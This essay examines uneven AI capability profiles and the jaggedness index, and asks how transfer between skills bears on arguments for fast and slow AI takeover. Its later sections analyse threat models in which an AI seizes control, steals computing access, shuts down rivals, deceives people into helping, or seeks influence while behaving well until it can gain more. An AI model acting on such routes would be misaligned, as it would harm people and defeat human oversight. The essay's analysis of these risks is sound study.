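# What uneven AI skills imply for general competence and for arguments about AI takeover

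## What a jagged capability profile is, and what transfer means

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text, and AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Their abilities are uneven. Howlett's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reports that the best model got six or seven of ten questions right in a 2026 test of research-level mathematics. Telling the time is harder for them. On ClockBench, which tests the reading of clocks with hands, the best model in Stanford University's AI Index of April 2026 was right 50.1% of the time and people 90.1%, according to the trade magazine R&D World. In an early round of the same test, people's median error was 3 minutes and the best model's was an hour, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio*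 (2026) gives as one reason that photographs of clocks on the internet mostly show the same few times, such as ten past ten.

Much thinking about AI risk assumes that competence in one domain carries over to others. On that assumption, an AI that was better than every human at designing AI would also be good at persuading people, planning a campaign or running a factory. The assumption matters, though perhaps not equally, to the argument that one self-improving system could seize control suddenly and to the argument that people could gradually lose control to many systems.

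A system's *capability profile* is how well it performs on each of a set of tasks or abilities. *Jaggedness* is how much the system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human pattern.

### Why the human pattern is the yardstick

A perfectly even profile would be a strange standard for a model, because no person has one. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out that even averages over many people have peaks and valleys. They call a model smooth if its peaks and valleys resemble the human ones, and jagged only to the extent that they differ. Human scores also make it possible to compare results from different tests, such as 13 marks out of 15 in a mathematics contest and 41% on a set of visual puzzles, because they show how hard each test is.

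"Easy" and "hard" are human measures, and the order of difficulty can be different for a model. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a model trained from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards, including boards it had not seen in training. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move away from the solution, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved. It had assigned its opening mistakes a probability above 97%.

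The training data caused this failure. Bhatia's million starting boards were random, and only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. Every solution ends with a final move, so the training data included a million of them, but practically always at the end of a long sequence. A nearly finished starting board, the easiest kind for a six-year-old, was therefore the kind least like the model's training examples. This was a toy model trained only on the puzzle, so the result doesn't show how often a leading commercial model will fail like this.

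### Where the word comes from

The observation is older than language models. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer match an adult at checkers or on an intelligence test, but very hard, perhaps impossible, to make it see and move as well as a one-year-old.

The word "jagged" comes from an experiment with management consultants. Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first posted their results as a working paper in September 2023. They recruited 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group and split them between two kinds of work:

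- 385 of them did up to 18 tasks around inventing and marketing a new shoe. Pretests had shown that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could do such tasks well from simple instructions.
- 373 of them had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most room to grow. They got a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer.

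Participants first did a similar task without AI, as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in prompting.

On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work, worked 25.1% faster, and scored 32% higher on quality on average. On the brand question, GPT-4 made consultants less accurate. Without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the instruction. Yet graders who did not know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even among the wrong ones.

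Dell'Acqua and his co-authors meant the two kinds of work to be comparably complex for a consultant, which makes the contrast interesting. But they also designed the brand question so that GPT-4 would struggle with it. The experiment therefore shows that realistic consulting work can include such questions, but it gives little evidence of how common they are. It also measured people working with the April 2023 version of GPT-4, which is far behind current models, and did not measure the model alone.

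Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, applied the word "jagged" to models rather than tasks. On 25 July 2024 he wrote of "jagged intelligence", meaning that the best models solve complex mathematical problems but still get very simple ones wrong, such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultant study, replied within minutes with a link to it, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the phrase there. O'Toole (2026) traced this exchange in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. By April 2025 Mollick was using "Jagged AGI" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that is superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, yet unreliable enough that it often takes a human expert to know where it can be trusted (quoted in Willison, 2025).

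The examples have changed since then. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a One Useful Thing review of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick wrote that the jaggedness now involved lapses of taste and judgment rather than simple errors. In one example, the model wrote a clever research paper that ran to 182 pages because it answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

Some economists use "jagged" to describe unevenness between similar prompts. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) describes a model that answers one prompt correctly and is confidently wrong on another that differs by a few words. Gans compares the model's knowledge to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the 8-metre spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Users likewise encounter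 the wide gaps in a model's knowledge more often than an average over gaps would suggest. Halving every span would still leave 80% of the walk on the longer ones. The takeover arguments depend more on unevenness between whole domains, such as programming and persuasion.

### Putting a number on it

Morris and colleagues propose an index for unevenness of that wider sort. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread:

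z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average. They then cap z at a limit, for instance 3 in either direction, so that one enormous score can't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the capped scores across all N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z − z̄)² ]

Their worked example uses two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, with a top mark of 15. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples.

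| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20, so z = 1.99 | 14.25, so z = 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual reasoning) | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41%, so z = −1.02 | 75%, so z = 0.47 |
| Mean z | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. That distance is 3.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.82 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tests, and its J is lower because its visual reasoning score rose by about 1.5 standard deviations while its mathematics score rose by only 0.3.

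This example illustrates a method, as Morris and colleagues stress, and two tasks are too few to establish how jagged either model is. Adding a third test on which both models did badly, perhaps clock reading, could change the results. The results also depend on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics average comes from contestants, whom the paper treats as experts, while the visual average comes from a broader public. If the mathematics average came from ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score would probably reach the cap of 3, and its index would then be 2.01.

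The cap can hide very high peaks. Suppose that a system's uncapped scores on two tasks are 3 and 0, and its successor's are 10 and 1. The gap between the scores has tripled, from 3 to 9. But capping reduces the successor's scores to 3 and 1, so the index falls from 1.5 to 1.0 and the successor appears less jagged. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and mention an alternative based on medians. For anyone worried about a single extraordinary ability, the uncapped profile is the one to look at.

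J also doesn't measure how good a system is. A system that is equally bad at everything, relative to people, gets 0, the score for a perfectly even profile. The result also depends on the list of tasks. Morris and colleagues discuss lists of cognitive abilities, practical skills and what people actually use AI for, and warn that a list with too few entries can hide important peaks and dips. Tools can also affect the result, since a model with a calculator or a search engine may have a different profile from the same model without them.

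### Three meanings of "general competence"

Someone who calls AI systems generally competent may mean that skills are correlated across models, so that a model that beats another at programming tends to beat it at law and chemistry too. Statisticians look for a *common factor* behind such a pattern, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. The person may instead mean that AI systems show *transfer*, which is improvement in one domain caused by training or improvement in another. Or they may mean that the systems have a high *capability floor*, which is the level a system reaches on its weakest relevant tasks.

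Each of these can be true while the other two are false. For example, three hypothetical companies could test their models on programming and negotiation, scoring each skill from 0 to 100.

| Company | How it trains | Scores (programming, negotiation) | What holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Trains each skill on its own data, with more of both every year | 20, 10; then 40, 20; then 60, 30 | Correlation |
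| B | Starts from a model at 10, 10 and trains one copy only on programming, another only on negotiation | 60, 15 and 15, 60 | Transfer |
| C | Trains each skill on its own data until the model is very good at it | 90, 90; 90, 95; 95, 90; 95, 95 | High floor |

Company A's programming and negotiation scores always rise together, but training in programming never improved its models' negotiation. The company's growing budget improved both skills, and even its latest model negotiates badly. At company B, a 50-point gain in programming raised negotiation by 5 points without any training in negotiation. This is real transfer, but it is so weak that the model with the higher programming score still negotiates worse. Company C's models are good at both skills, but neither skill improved the other, and a model's programming score does not predict its negotiation score.

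Company A's case matters most for interpreting the evidence on jaggedness, because its models are lopsided every year, yet their scores correlate perfectly. The two Gemini models are a little like this, since both had uneven profiles and the newer one scored higher on both tests. So a collection of odd failures doesn't refute a claim that scores correlate, but we also can't infer transfer from a strong correlation.

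People confuse these claims. In a 2024 post that The Indian Express quoted, Karpathy contrasted AI with human brains, whose abilities he said are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. The first part is about correlation, but the second could describe transfer or just growing up. Mitchell (2026) observes in *Jagged Intelligence* that having one skill often predicts having similar skills in humans, but not in AI. She then cites the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who thinks models generalise far worse than people do. Her observation is about correlation, whereas his view is much closer to a claim about transfer.

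Transfer matters in practice because developers can't train every skill equally well. They have an advantage wherever they can use a *verifiable reward*, a training signal that a computer produces by automatically checking an answer, such as a proof or a piece of software that must pass a test. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) says that AI has done best in fields with plentiful data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers. Mathematics is one such field. About five years ago, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, OpenAI's researchers celebrated a model that scored 55% on a test of basic word problems, on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. OpenAI now says that its models have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Negotiation can't be checked automatically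 in this way. If transfer is weak, models will tend to remain strongest at skills that can be, whereas strong transfer would mean that training on proofs and code also makes models better negotiators, even if the company never set out to improve that skill.

### Fast and slow takeover

In a *fast takeover*, a single AI system improves itself quickly and seizes control before others can respond, so any struggle is short.

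In a *slow takeover*, control passes from humans over years, through many AI systems and institutions. There may be no single system in charge at the end and no particular day on which people lost control.

Both terms describe how control changes hands. How quickly AI capabilities grow is a separate matter, which writers on AI risk often call "takeoff". Takeover could be slow even if capabilities grew very fast, for example if a dozen competing companies advanced at once, no single system got ahead of the rest, and governments and firms went on handing decisions to AI for another ten years. Capabilities could also grow slowly for decades until one system became able to improve itself quickly and took control within a week.

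## What the fast and slow takeover arguments assume about transfer

The argument for a fast takeover grew out of the idea that machines could design better machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design an even better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought people would then never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

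This argument doesn't depend on transfer, because Good assumed that his machine was better than people at everything and inferred that it would be better at designing machines. Later versions often start instead with a system that is very good at designing AI, and infer that this system, or something it builds, will become very good at everything else. That inference could fail even if the system did improve itself.

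### The fast argument in five premises

1. People will build an AI system that is better than they are at designing AI systems.
2. A better designer can design a successor that is better again, by at least the same proportion.
3. As the ability to design AI grows, so do the other abilities that a takeover requires.
4. All this happens within one project, too quickly for anyone else to catch up or intervene.
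5. The system has goals that taking control would serve, and nothing stops it from acting on them.

If all five premises are true, a single system seizes control. The list combines several people's work. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues for an explosion of abilities but not for a takeover, and Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, covers much of the rest. The fifth premise has little to do with transfer. Yudkowsky supports it by arguing that an AI could have almost any goal, and that more matter and energy would help it achieve nearly any goal, including making paperclips.

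Transfer is most obvious in the third premise, but the first two also rely on it, because designing AI takes more than one skill. Designers have to write code, decide which experiments are worth running, and interpret the results. A system that learned mainly to write software would need the other two skills before it could replace its designers.

### How each designer could build a better one

Chalmers, a philosopher, states the second premise carefully. He uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

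If each generation of AI is 10% better than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold improvement. But if the gains kept halving, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no generation would ever be more than about 21% better than the starting point. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle to self-improvement, though he doubts they would stop it. He points out that among humans, a fairly small difference in design ability can lead to a huge difference in what people design, as it did between Turing, whose designs led to the computer, and the average person, whose designs lead to nothing of importance.

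Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that neither Chalmers nor the philosopher Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), adequately supports the growth his argument assumes. If Thorstad is right, the argument for a fast takeover fails whether or not skills transfer.

Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats self-improvement as an investment in which an AI uses some of its thinking to improve itself and gets more thinking in return. He compares the rate of return to k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in a nuclear reactor. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same k and no delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled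 every tenth of a second.

The delay for an AI might be the time it takes to build new chip factories. Yudkowsky expects that an AI could avoid this delay for a while by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing access to existing computers. This expectation also supports the fourth premise. He suggests that if the leading project is seven days ahead when its AI takes off, those seven days could become a large enough gap for that AI to shut down its competitors. He also describes the opposite extreme, where AI systems trade improvements so freely that none gets far ahead. He leans towards a single winner but doesn't rule out the other outcome. The disagreement over these outcomes is about whether improvements spread between projects, so it would remain even if everyone agreed about transfer between skills.

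### When one ability explodes, do the others follow?

Chalmers worked out the third premise because he wanted an argument that did not depend on the existence of intelligence. Many researchers believe that people have a general intelligence, often labelled g, which correlates with many mental abilities. Others deny this, and even if it's true of people, the same correlations might not hold in machines. So he replaces intelligence with two capacities: G, which amplifies itself, as programming ability might, and H, which is some capacity that people care about. His examples of H include doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace and being happy. Most of these don't amplify themselves. Being good at making peace, for example, doesn't make a system good at building better peacemakers. An H of this kind will explode only if it is correlated with a capacity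 that does amplify itself.

The mathematics is short. Let G(x) be system x's programming ability, and let G′(x) be the highest programming ability that x could give to a system it built. G amplifies itself if two things are true. People must be able to build a system with more programming ability than they have, and multiplying G by any factor must multiply G′ by at least that factor. Call people AI₀, and suppose that the first system they build, AI₁, has δ times their programming ability, where δ is greater than 1. Then AI₁ can build an AI₂ with at least δ times its own ability, AI₂ can do the same, and after n steps:

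G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI₀)

This derivation is only about programming ability, so the hundredth generation could program far better than any human and still negotiate no better than a child.

To draw a conclusion about H, Chalmers also needs the premise that G "loosely tracks" H. This means that for any level of H, every system in the lineage with a high enough G exceeds that level. H can improve more slowly than G. In one of his examples, a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G. If programming improved 10% per generation, it would improve a hundredfold in 49 generations, and the other ability would take 73 to do the same.

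The delay could be much longer. Suppose a system's negotiation score rises by one point whenever its programming ability improves tenfold. Programming then loosely tracks negotiation, because enough programming ability will give any score. But each point takes about 24 generations, so negotiation improves at a steady pace while programming explodes. Chalmers concludes that H will explode with G, but loose tracking guarantees only that H will eventually reach any given level. A fast takeover requires H to rise quickly, and if it doesn't, people and rival systems may have time to respond.

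Past correlations between skills could also mislead. Suppose that a model from the hypothetical company A, which trained programming and negotiation separately, took over its own development and worked only on programming. Its negotiation would not improve, despite the earlier correlation between the two skills. The formal version of Chalmers's argument avoids relying on past correlations because it requires G to track H in the systems that the lineage later produces. Test scores from existing models are only indirect evidence that it will.

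Chalmers offers two ways to make the condition easier to meet. First, the correlation only has to hold for one type of system, provided the lineage keeps to that type. Second, G can correlate with H′, the capacity to create systems that have H, instead of with H itself. A brilliant designer might be able to create happy systems without being happy, and an AI that negotiated badly might be able to build one that negotiated well. He calls the strength of these correlations an open question, but suspects that enough capacities will correlate with G to make any explosion interesting.

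Bostrom relies on a similar idea. He lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might have:

- intelligence amplification, which means improving its own intelligence
- strategising
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research
- economic productivity

The first matters most here because a system that can increase its own intelligence has "all other intellectual abilities" within its "indirect reach". It can develop new skills when it needs them, so it could start with only the first superpower and acquire the other five.

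This requires skill at building AI programmers to carry over to building AI negotiators. It doesn't require the kind of transfer that company B showed, where training a model only in programming made it slightly better at negotiation. An automated designer can check a program with a quick test, but to check a negotiator it needs people for the negotiator to deal with, or a simulation of people that it has good reason to trust, and even the best AI designer in the world might have no experience of either.

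In Yudkowsky's story of a rapid takeoff, an AI works in several different fields. It improves its own software, becomes able to predict protein structures, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the products to build molecular machines. When he wrote this, nobody could reliably predict protein structures. DeepMind largely solved that problem in 2020 with a program that did nothing else. So at least one step in the story didn't need a broadly capable system, and a self-improving AI could use a specialised tool for it. But the program did not set off an intelligence explosion, and it could not have persuaded a laboratory to make the proteins.

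### Hanson's objection

In *The Betterness Explosion*, the economist Hanson (2011) argues against this with a parody. Suppose someone discovers a general theory of betterness. He uses it to become healthier, richer, sexier and better organised, and to make the theory itself better. After a few rounds he is so much better than everyone else that he can conquer the world. Nobody worries about this, because nobody expects to find such a theory.

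Hanson thinks people who fear an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" to mean much the same as mental betterness. When we call a person or a company intelligent, he argues, we mean that they have many useful abilities. There is generally no quick way to improve them all, and most theories that help us improve anything apply to a fairly narrow range of abilities. The exception is when something is holding many abilities back, because removing it can improve them all at once, as when a heavily drugged person sobers up.

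Hanson's second objection is about competition. He thinks no single AI project will improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. In a later post he compares AI to industry, which took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Someone in the year 1000 who heard that "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured a blacksmith forging one by himself while everyone bowed down to him. *Fund UberTool?*, from his debate with Yudkowsky, applies the same doubt to a company that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to improve one another. Such bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, he says, and at most three in human history have had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

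Chalmers had answered part of the first objection a year earlier. His argument with G and H does not depend on a general theory of intelligence. If programming ability amplifies itself and other abilities improve with it, the argument works even if "intelligence" is only a name for a large collection of skills.

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains. To illustrate the breadth this requires, he notes that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. He puts little weight on the definition, though. He says that if a program becomes able to invent molecular nanotechnology after working on its own code for a week, any definition that doesn't count this as self-improvement is wrong.

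He also describes what looks like a counterexample to Hanson. The human brain is fairly similar in design to the chimpanzee's, yet humans are better at an enormous range of things. Evolution seems to have produced changes that improved many abilities together, without anyone having a theory of betterness. This suggests such changes are possible, but it's a single case, and language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge also account for part of the difference.

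The best reply is probably Chalmers's H′, because it doesn't require many abilities to improve together. An AI that is good enough at design could build each missing skill separately. But this doesn't answer Hanson's point about effort. If persuasion, planning and laboratory work each need their own data and trials, the AI still has to do all that work, and the fourth premise gives it very little time. Much therefore depends on how far design skill speeds up the work, and neither Chalmers nor Hanson has evidence on that.

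Even Hanson doesn't think a takeover would require an AI to be good at everything. In a 2017 post, he says that in a typical explosion, a small team's AI becomes more effective than the entire rest of the world at one or more key tasks, such as innovation or theft. An AI that could steal on that scale could use the money to pay people to do whatever it did badly.

The fast argument requires one centre of control, but perhaps not one model with every skill. Yudkowsky writes of an "agency" rather than an agent to include well-coordinated groups. He also thinks an intelligence explosion could begin with an AI that was very good at computer science but not yet at manipulating people. By the time of the takeover, the AI would have to learn the missing skills, build systems that had them, or get help from people.

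### The slow argument in five premises

In a slow takeover, no system has to improve itself, and nobody has to lose a fight. Two works give the main versions of this argument. The first is *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The second is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. Together they suggest the following premises:

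1. AI systems become cheaper or better than people at most of the work that companies, governments and other institutions depend on.
2. Competition pushes institutions to give that work to AI.
3. The systems are better at achieving what is easy to measure than what people actually want.
4. Institutions that no longer depend on people's work serve people less well.
5. People who lose influence over one institution find it harder to keep influence over the rest, until they can't get it back.

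The third premise comes from Christiano. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between tasks where success can be tested quickly and tasks where it can't. A campaign that wants someone to vote for a particular candidate can try thousands of messages and use more of the ones that work. Helping the same person decide whether that candidate would bring about the society they want is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good. Police forces, for example, could become very good at reducing complaints, partly by hiding their failures. For a while everything would seem to be going well, and people's own reasoning about the future would gradually have less influence.

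This premise is unusual because it depends on transfer being weak. If learning to reach measurable targets also made systems just as good at helping people work out what they want, the gap would be smaller. Strong transfer wouldn't necessarily close it, because transfer of ability doesn't change what a system aims at. A system might understand that citizens want less crime and still aim to reduce complaints instead, because its developers rewarded it for that.

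Christiano's second story ends more violently. Some systems start to seek influence for its own sake, and they behave well as long as that gets them more of it. Institutions come to depend on them. Then a war or a natural disaster makes some of them fail, their failures cause others, and people can't regain control. These systems have to be broader than those in the first story, since each must understand enough about its situation to know when good behaviour will gain it influence. But a system could have that understanding and still be bad at most jobs other than its own.

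Kulveit and colleagues concentrate on the last two premises. They argue that institutions serve people both because people steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and a ruler who relies on human soldiers has to worry that they might refuse an order. If AI did the work and paid most of the taxes, and machines did the fighting, those reasons would weaken even if elections went ahead as usual. Economic power also helps shape laws and culture, so people's loss of influence in one area would lead to losses in others. In this account, no AI system has to plan a takeover or even understand that one is happening.

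The slow argument also doesn't require any single system to be broadly able. A bank could use one system to decide on loans, a ministry another to assess benefit claims, and a newspaper a third to choose its stories, even if none of them could do the others' jobs. The capability floor of each system matters less for this argument than how good the best available system is at each job. Company A could contribute to a slow takeover without any transfer if it had enough money to train a separate skill for every kind of work.

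But together the systems have to cover a lot of work, and transfer affects how soon they could. Developers have good reason to train models in programming, because millions of people do it for a living, but few developers would collect data on negotiating fishing quotas between two small countries. If transfer is strong, models may become good at thousands of rare tasks that nobody trained them on. If it's weak, people will keep doing those tasks until someone pays to automate each one or reorganises the work to make the task unnecessary.

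It is hard to say how much work AI would have to take over before people lost their influence. People could lose most of their jobs and keep a lot of influence if the remaining jobs were ones that no government could do without. A state that still needed human soldiers, nurses and engineers would have to keep them on its side. But people might lose influence well before AI could do everything, since a government that gets nearly all its revenue from automated companies has little financial reason to listen to everyone else. So the slow argument can hold even if every individual system has large gaps, but it may not hold if all the systems share the same gap.

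| Premise | What must transfer to what | Within one system or across many | What could replace transfer if it failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast 1 and 2: AI designs better AI, generation after generation | Skill at writing code, to the rest of AI research, such as choosing experiments | Within one system, or a group under one centre of control | Human researchers could do the missing parts, which would slow the process and let them watch it. The system could also try a very large number of designs. |
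| Fast 3: other abilities grow with the ability to design AI | Skill at designing AI, to planning, persuasion, hacking and so on; or skill at building programmers, to building systems with those other skills | Within one system, or from a designer to the systems it builds | The system could use existing specialised tools, pay or deceive people into helping, or be overwhelmingly good at one key task. |
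| Slow 1: AI does most of the work that institutions depend on | Skill at common, profitable tasks, to rare ones | Across many systems | Developers could train a system for each job over many years, and institutions could reorganise work around what AI does well. |
| Slow 3: AI is better at measurable goals than at what people want | Nothing; weak transfer from measurable to unmeasurable goals supports the premise | Separately in each of many systems | The premise needs no replacement. |
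| Slow 5, in Christiano's second story: people can't take influence back from systems that seek it | Skill at an assigned job, to understanding when good behaviour brings more influence | Within each of many systems | Institutions could keep copying whichever systems happened to gain influence, even if those systems understood little. |

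## Two readings of uneven skills: many trained skills or one ability with gaps

When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes a table of test scores, most of which have gone up. The tests cover very different things, so it is odd that they improve together. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham, who leads the research organisation's benchmarking team, offers two explanations, which he describes as two worlds we might be living in.

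In the *deep* world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the *contingent* world, a model has many separate abilities, and each takes completely different work to improve. Developers do all this work because customers want models that can do many things.

A model's uneven skills can be explained in two ways. The *contingent reading* is that they mostly reflect what developers trained, and a weak spot is a skill they left out. The *deep reading* is that the model has one broad ability, and a weak spot is where something prevents the model from using it.

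### What each reading predicts about a new task

Suppose someone invents a card game, keeps the rules secret until the test, and asks ten models to play it. If the deep reading is right, the models that score best on other tests should play best, and next year's models should play better still, even though no developer has heard of the game. If the contingent reading is right, scores on other tests will barely help predict which models play best, and next year's models will improve only if someone trains them on something very similar.

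Neither extreme fits the history of AI. Burnham points out that DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, which would be impossible if developers could only raise one general ability. But training early large language models to predict ordinary web text made them better at many language tasks than programs built specially for those tasks. So it makes more sense to ask how much of an improvement carries over to untrained tasks. If models gained 20 points on the tasks their developers trained and 15 on the secret card game, the world would be fairly deep, but if they gained only 1 point on the card game, it would be close to contingent.

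Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent reading. He sees weak evidence that skills need separate work in Anthropic's Claude models, which have been unusually good at working with software tools but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. He gives more weight to how much developers spend on specialised training data, though they might buy it even if training carried over well from one skill to another. In a contingent world, he writes, someone has to pay for every percentage point on every test. Models could still improve at almost everything, but only while investors kept funding the work.

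The card game experiment is hard to run. Researchers outside AI companies don't know what data the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Burnham also suspects that tests attract more attention when leading models do badly on them, which would make failures on strange tasks seem more common than they are.

The closest thing to a result comes from Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026), in which Burnham returned to the subject. Models had improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch has not disclosed, and Burnham thinks developers probably had not trained them specifically on it. On MirrorCode, a test of writing large software packages from scratch, models did nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones.

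These results count against a strict contingent reading, in which nothing carries over from one skill to another. But puzzles from one game may resemble puzzles from another, and two programming languages have far more in common than programming has with negotiation. Burnham says it is less clear how well models do further from their training, especially on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

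### The case for many trained skills

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, distinguishes skill from intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and the amount of practice it had. A chess program that has played millions of games against itself may be extremely skilled but, by this definition, not very intelligent. Enough training data can make a system skilled at a particular task without making it any better at learning the next one. "What it has is a lot of different skills," Chollet said of AI, as quoted in Metz (2026), *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*.

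Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so high scores on many tests don't show whether a model has one general ability or many trained skills. Two models could get identical scores on a hundred tests, one after little practice on each and the other after its developer bought training data for all of them. Only the first model's scores would give us much reason to expect it to do well on a new test.

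Karpathy explains uneven skills mainly by developers' choices. According to online notes on his views, titled *Jagged Intelligence*, he thinks models are strongest where developers can use verifiable rewards, and that their abilities also depend on what data a company happens to include in the initial training. For example, he says GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5 largely because someone at OpenAI had added a lot of chess data, although the improvement looked like a result of making the model bigger. The notes are second-hand, so the anecdote is weak evidence about GPT-4, but it illustrates how easily an observer could mistake a new trained skill for a rise in general ability.

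Bhatia's 15-puzzle model is useful here because we know everything it saw in training. Bhatia invented a language with 17 symbols: one for each of the 15 tiles, one for the empty square, and a full stop to mark a solved board. Each sentence lists the 16 squares of a starting board, followed by the tiles to move, in order. A conventional solving program wrote the sentences, and the model learned to predict the next symbol.

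Before training, the model's moves were random and mostly impossible. After training, it made exactly the moves the solving program would have made on 2,996 of the 3,000 scrambled test boards. Bhatia says that if a person played like this, we would reasonably conclude they knew how to solve the puzzle.

Yet this same model failed on a board one move from the solution, so it doesn't seem to have learned a general rule for solving any board. It had learned to continue the solving program's solutions from the kind of board where they usually start. The obvious way to make it handle nearly finished boards would be to add some to the training data, as we would expect on the contingent reading.

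Models also learn in an unfamiliar order. When people add long numbers by hand, they start with the units, because they may have to carry a digit to the next column. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes experiments in which transformers, the type of network used in language models, learned to get the thousands digit right first and worked down to the units. This happened both when the models wrote their answers in the usual order and when they wrote the units first, which should have been easier. For part of the training, the models could therefore get the thousands digit right but not the units, which a teacher would not expect of a child.

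Mitchell describes similar surprises in full-sized language models. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the kiwis' size doesn't affect the total. In 2025 the researchers found that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems like this than on the originals. Newer models may well do better, since Metz reports that companies have fixed many of the weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025. How they fixed them matters, because training a model on thousands of problems with irrelevant details would fix this weakness but might not help with others.

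Impressive successes can also come from training data that contained the same or similar problems. Mitchell notes that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. This suggests that the older problems, or ones very like them, were in the data. Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here's Why* gives another example. ChatGPT immediately solved a puzzle about finding which of several switches controls a lightbulb upstairs, but the magazine had suggested the same solution in 2014. The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama told the magazine that whenever the model gets logic right, this only proves that its training data contained a lot of that logic.

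Toyama's claim goes too far. It could explain away any success, because hardly anyone can check what was in the training data. The comparison of programming problems by date is better evidence because it could have had the opposite result. *AI in 2025*, a review of the year's progress, is more cautious and describes the apparent gains as an unknown mixture of real general improvement, test questions that leaked into the training data, and optimisation for particular tests.

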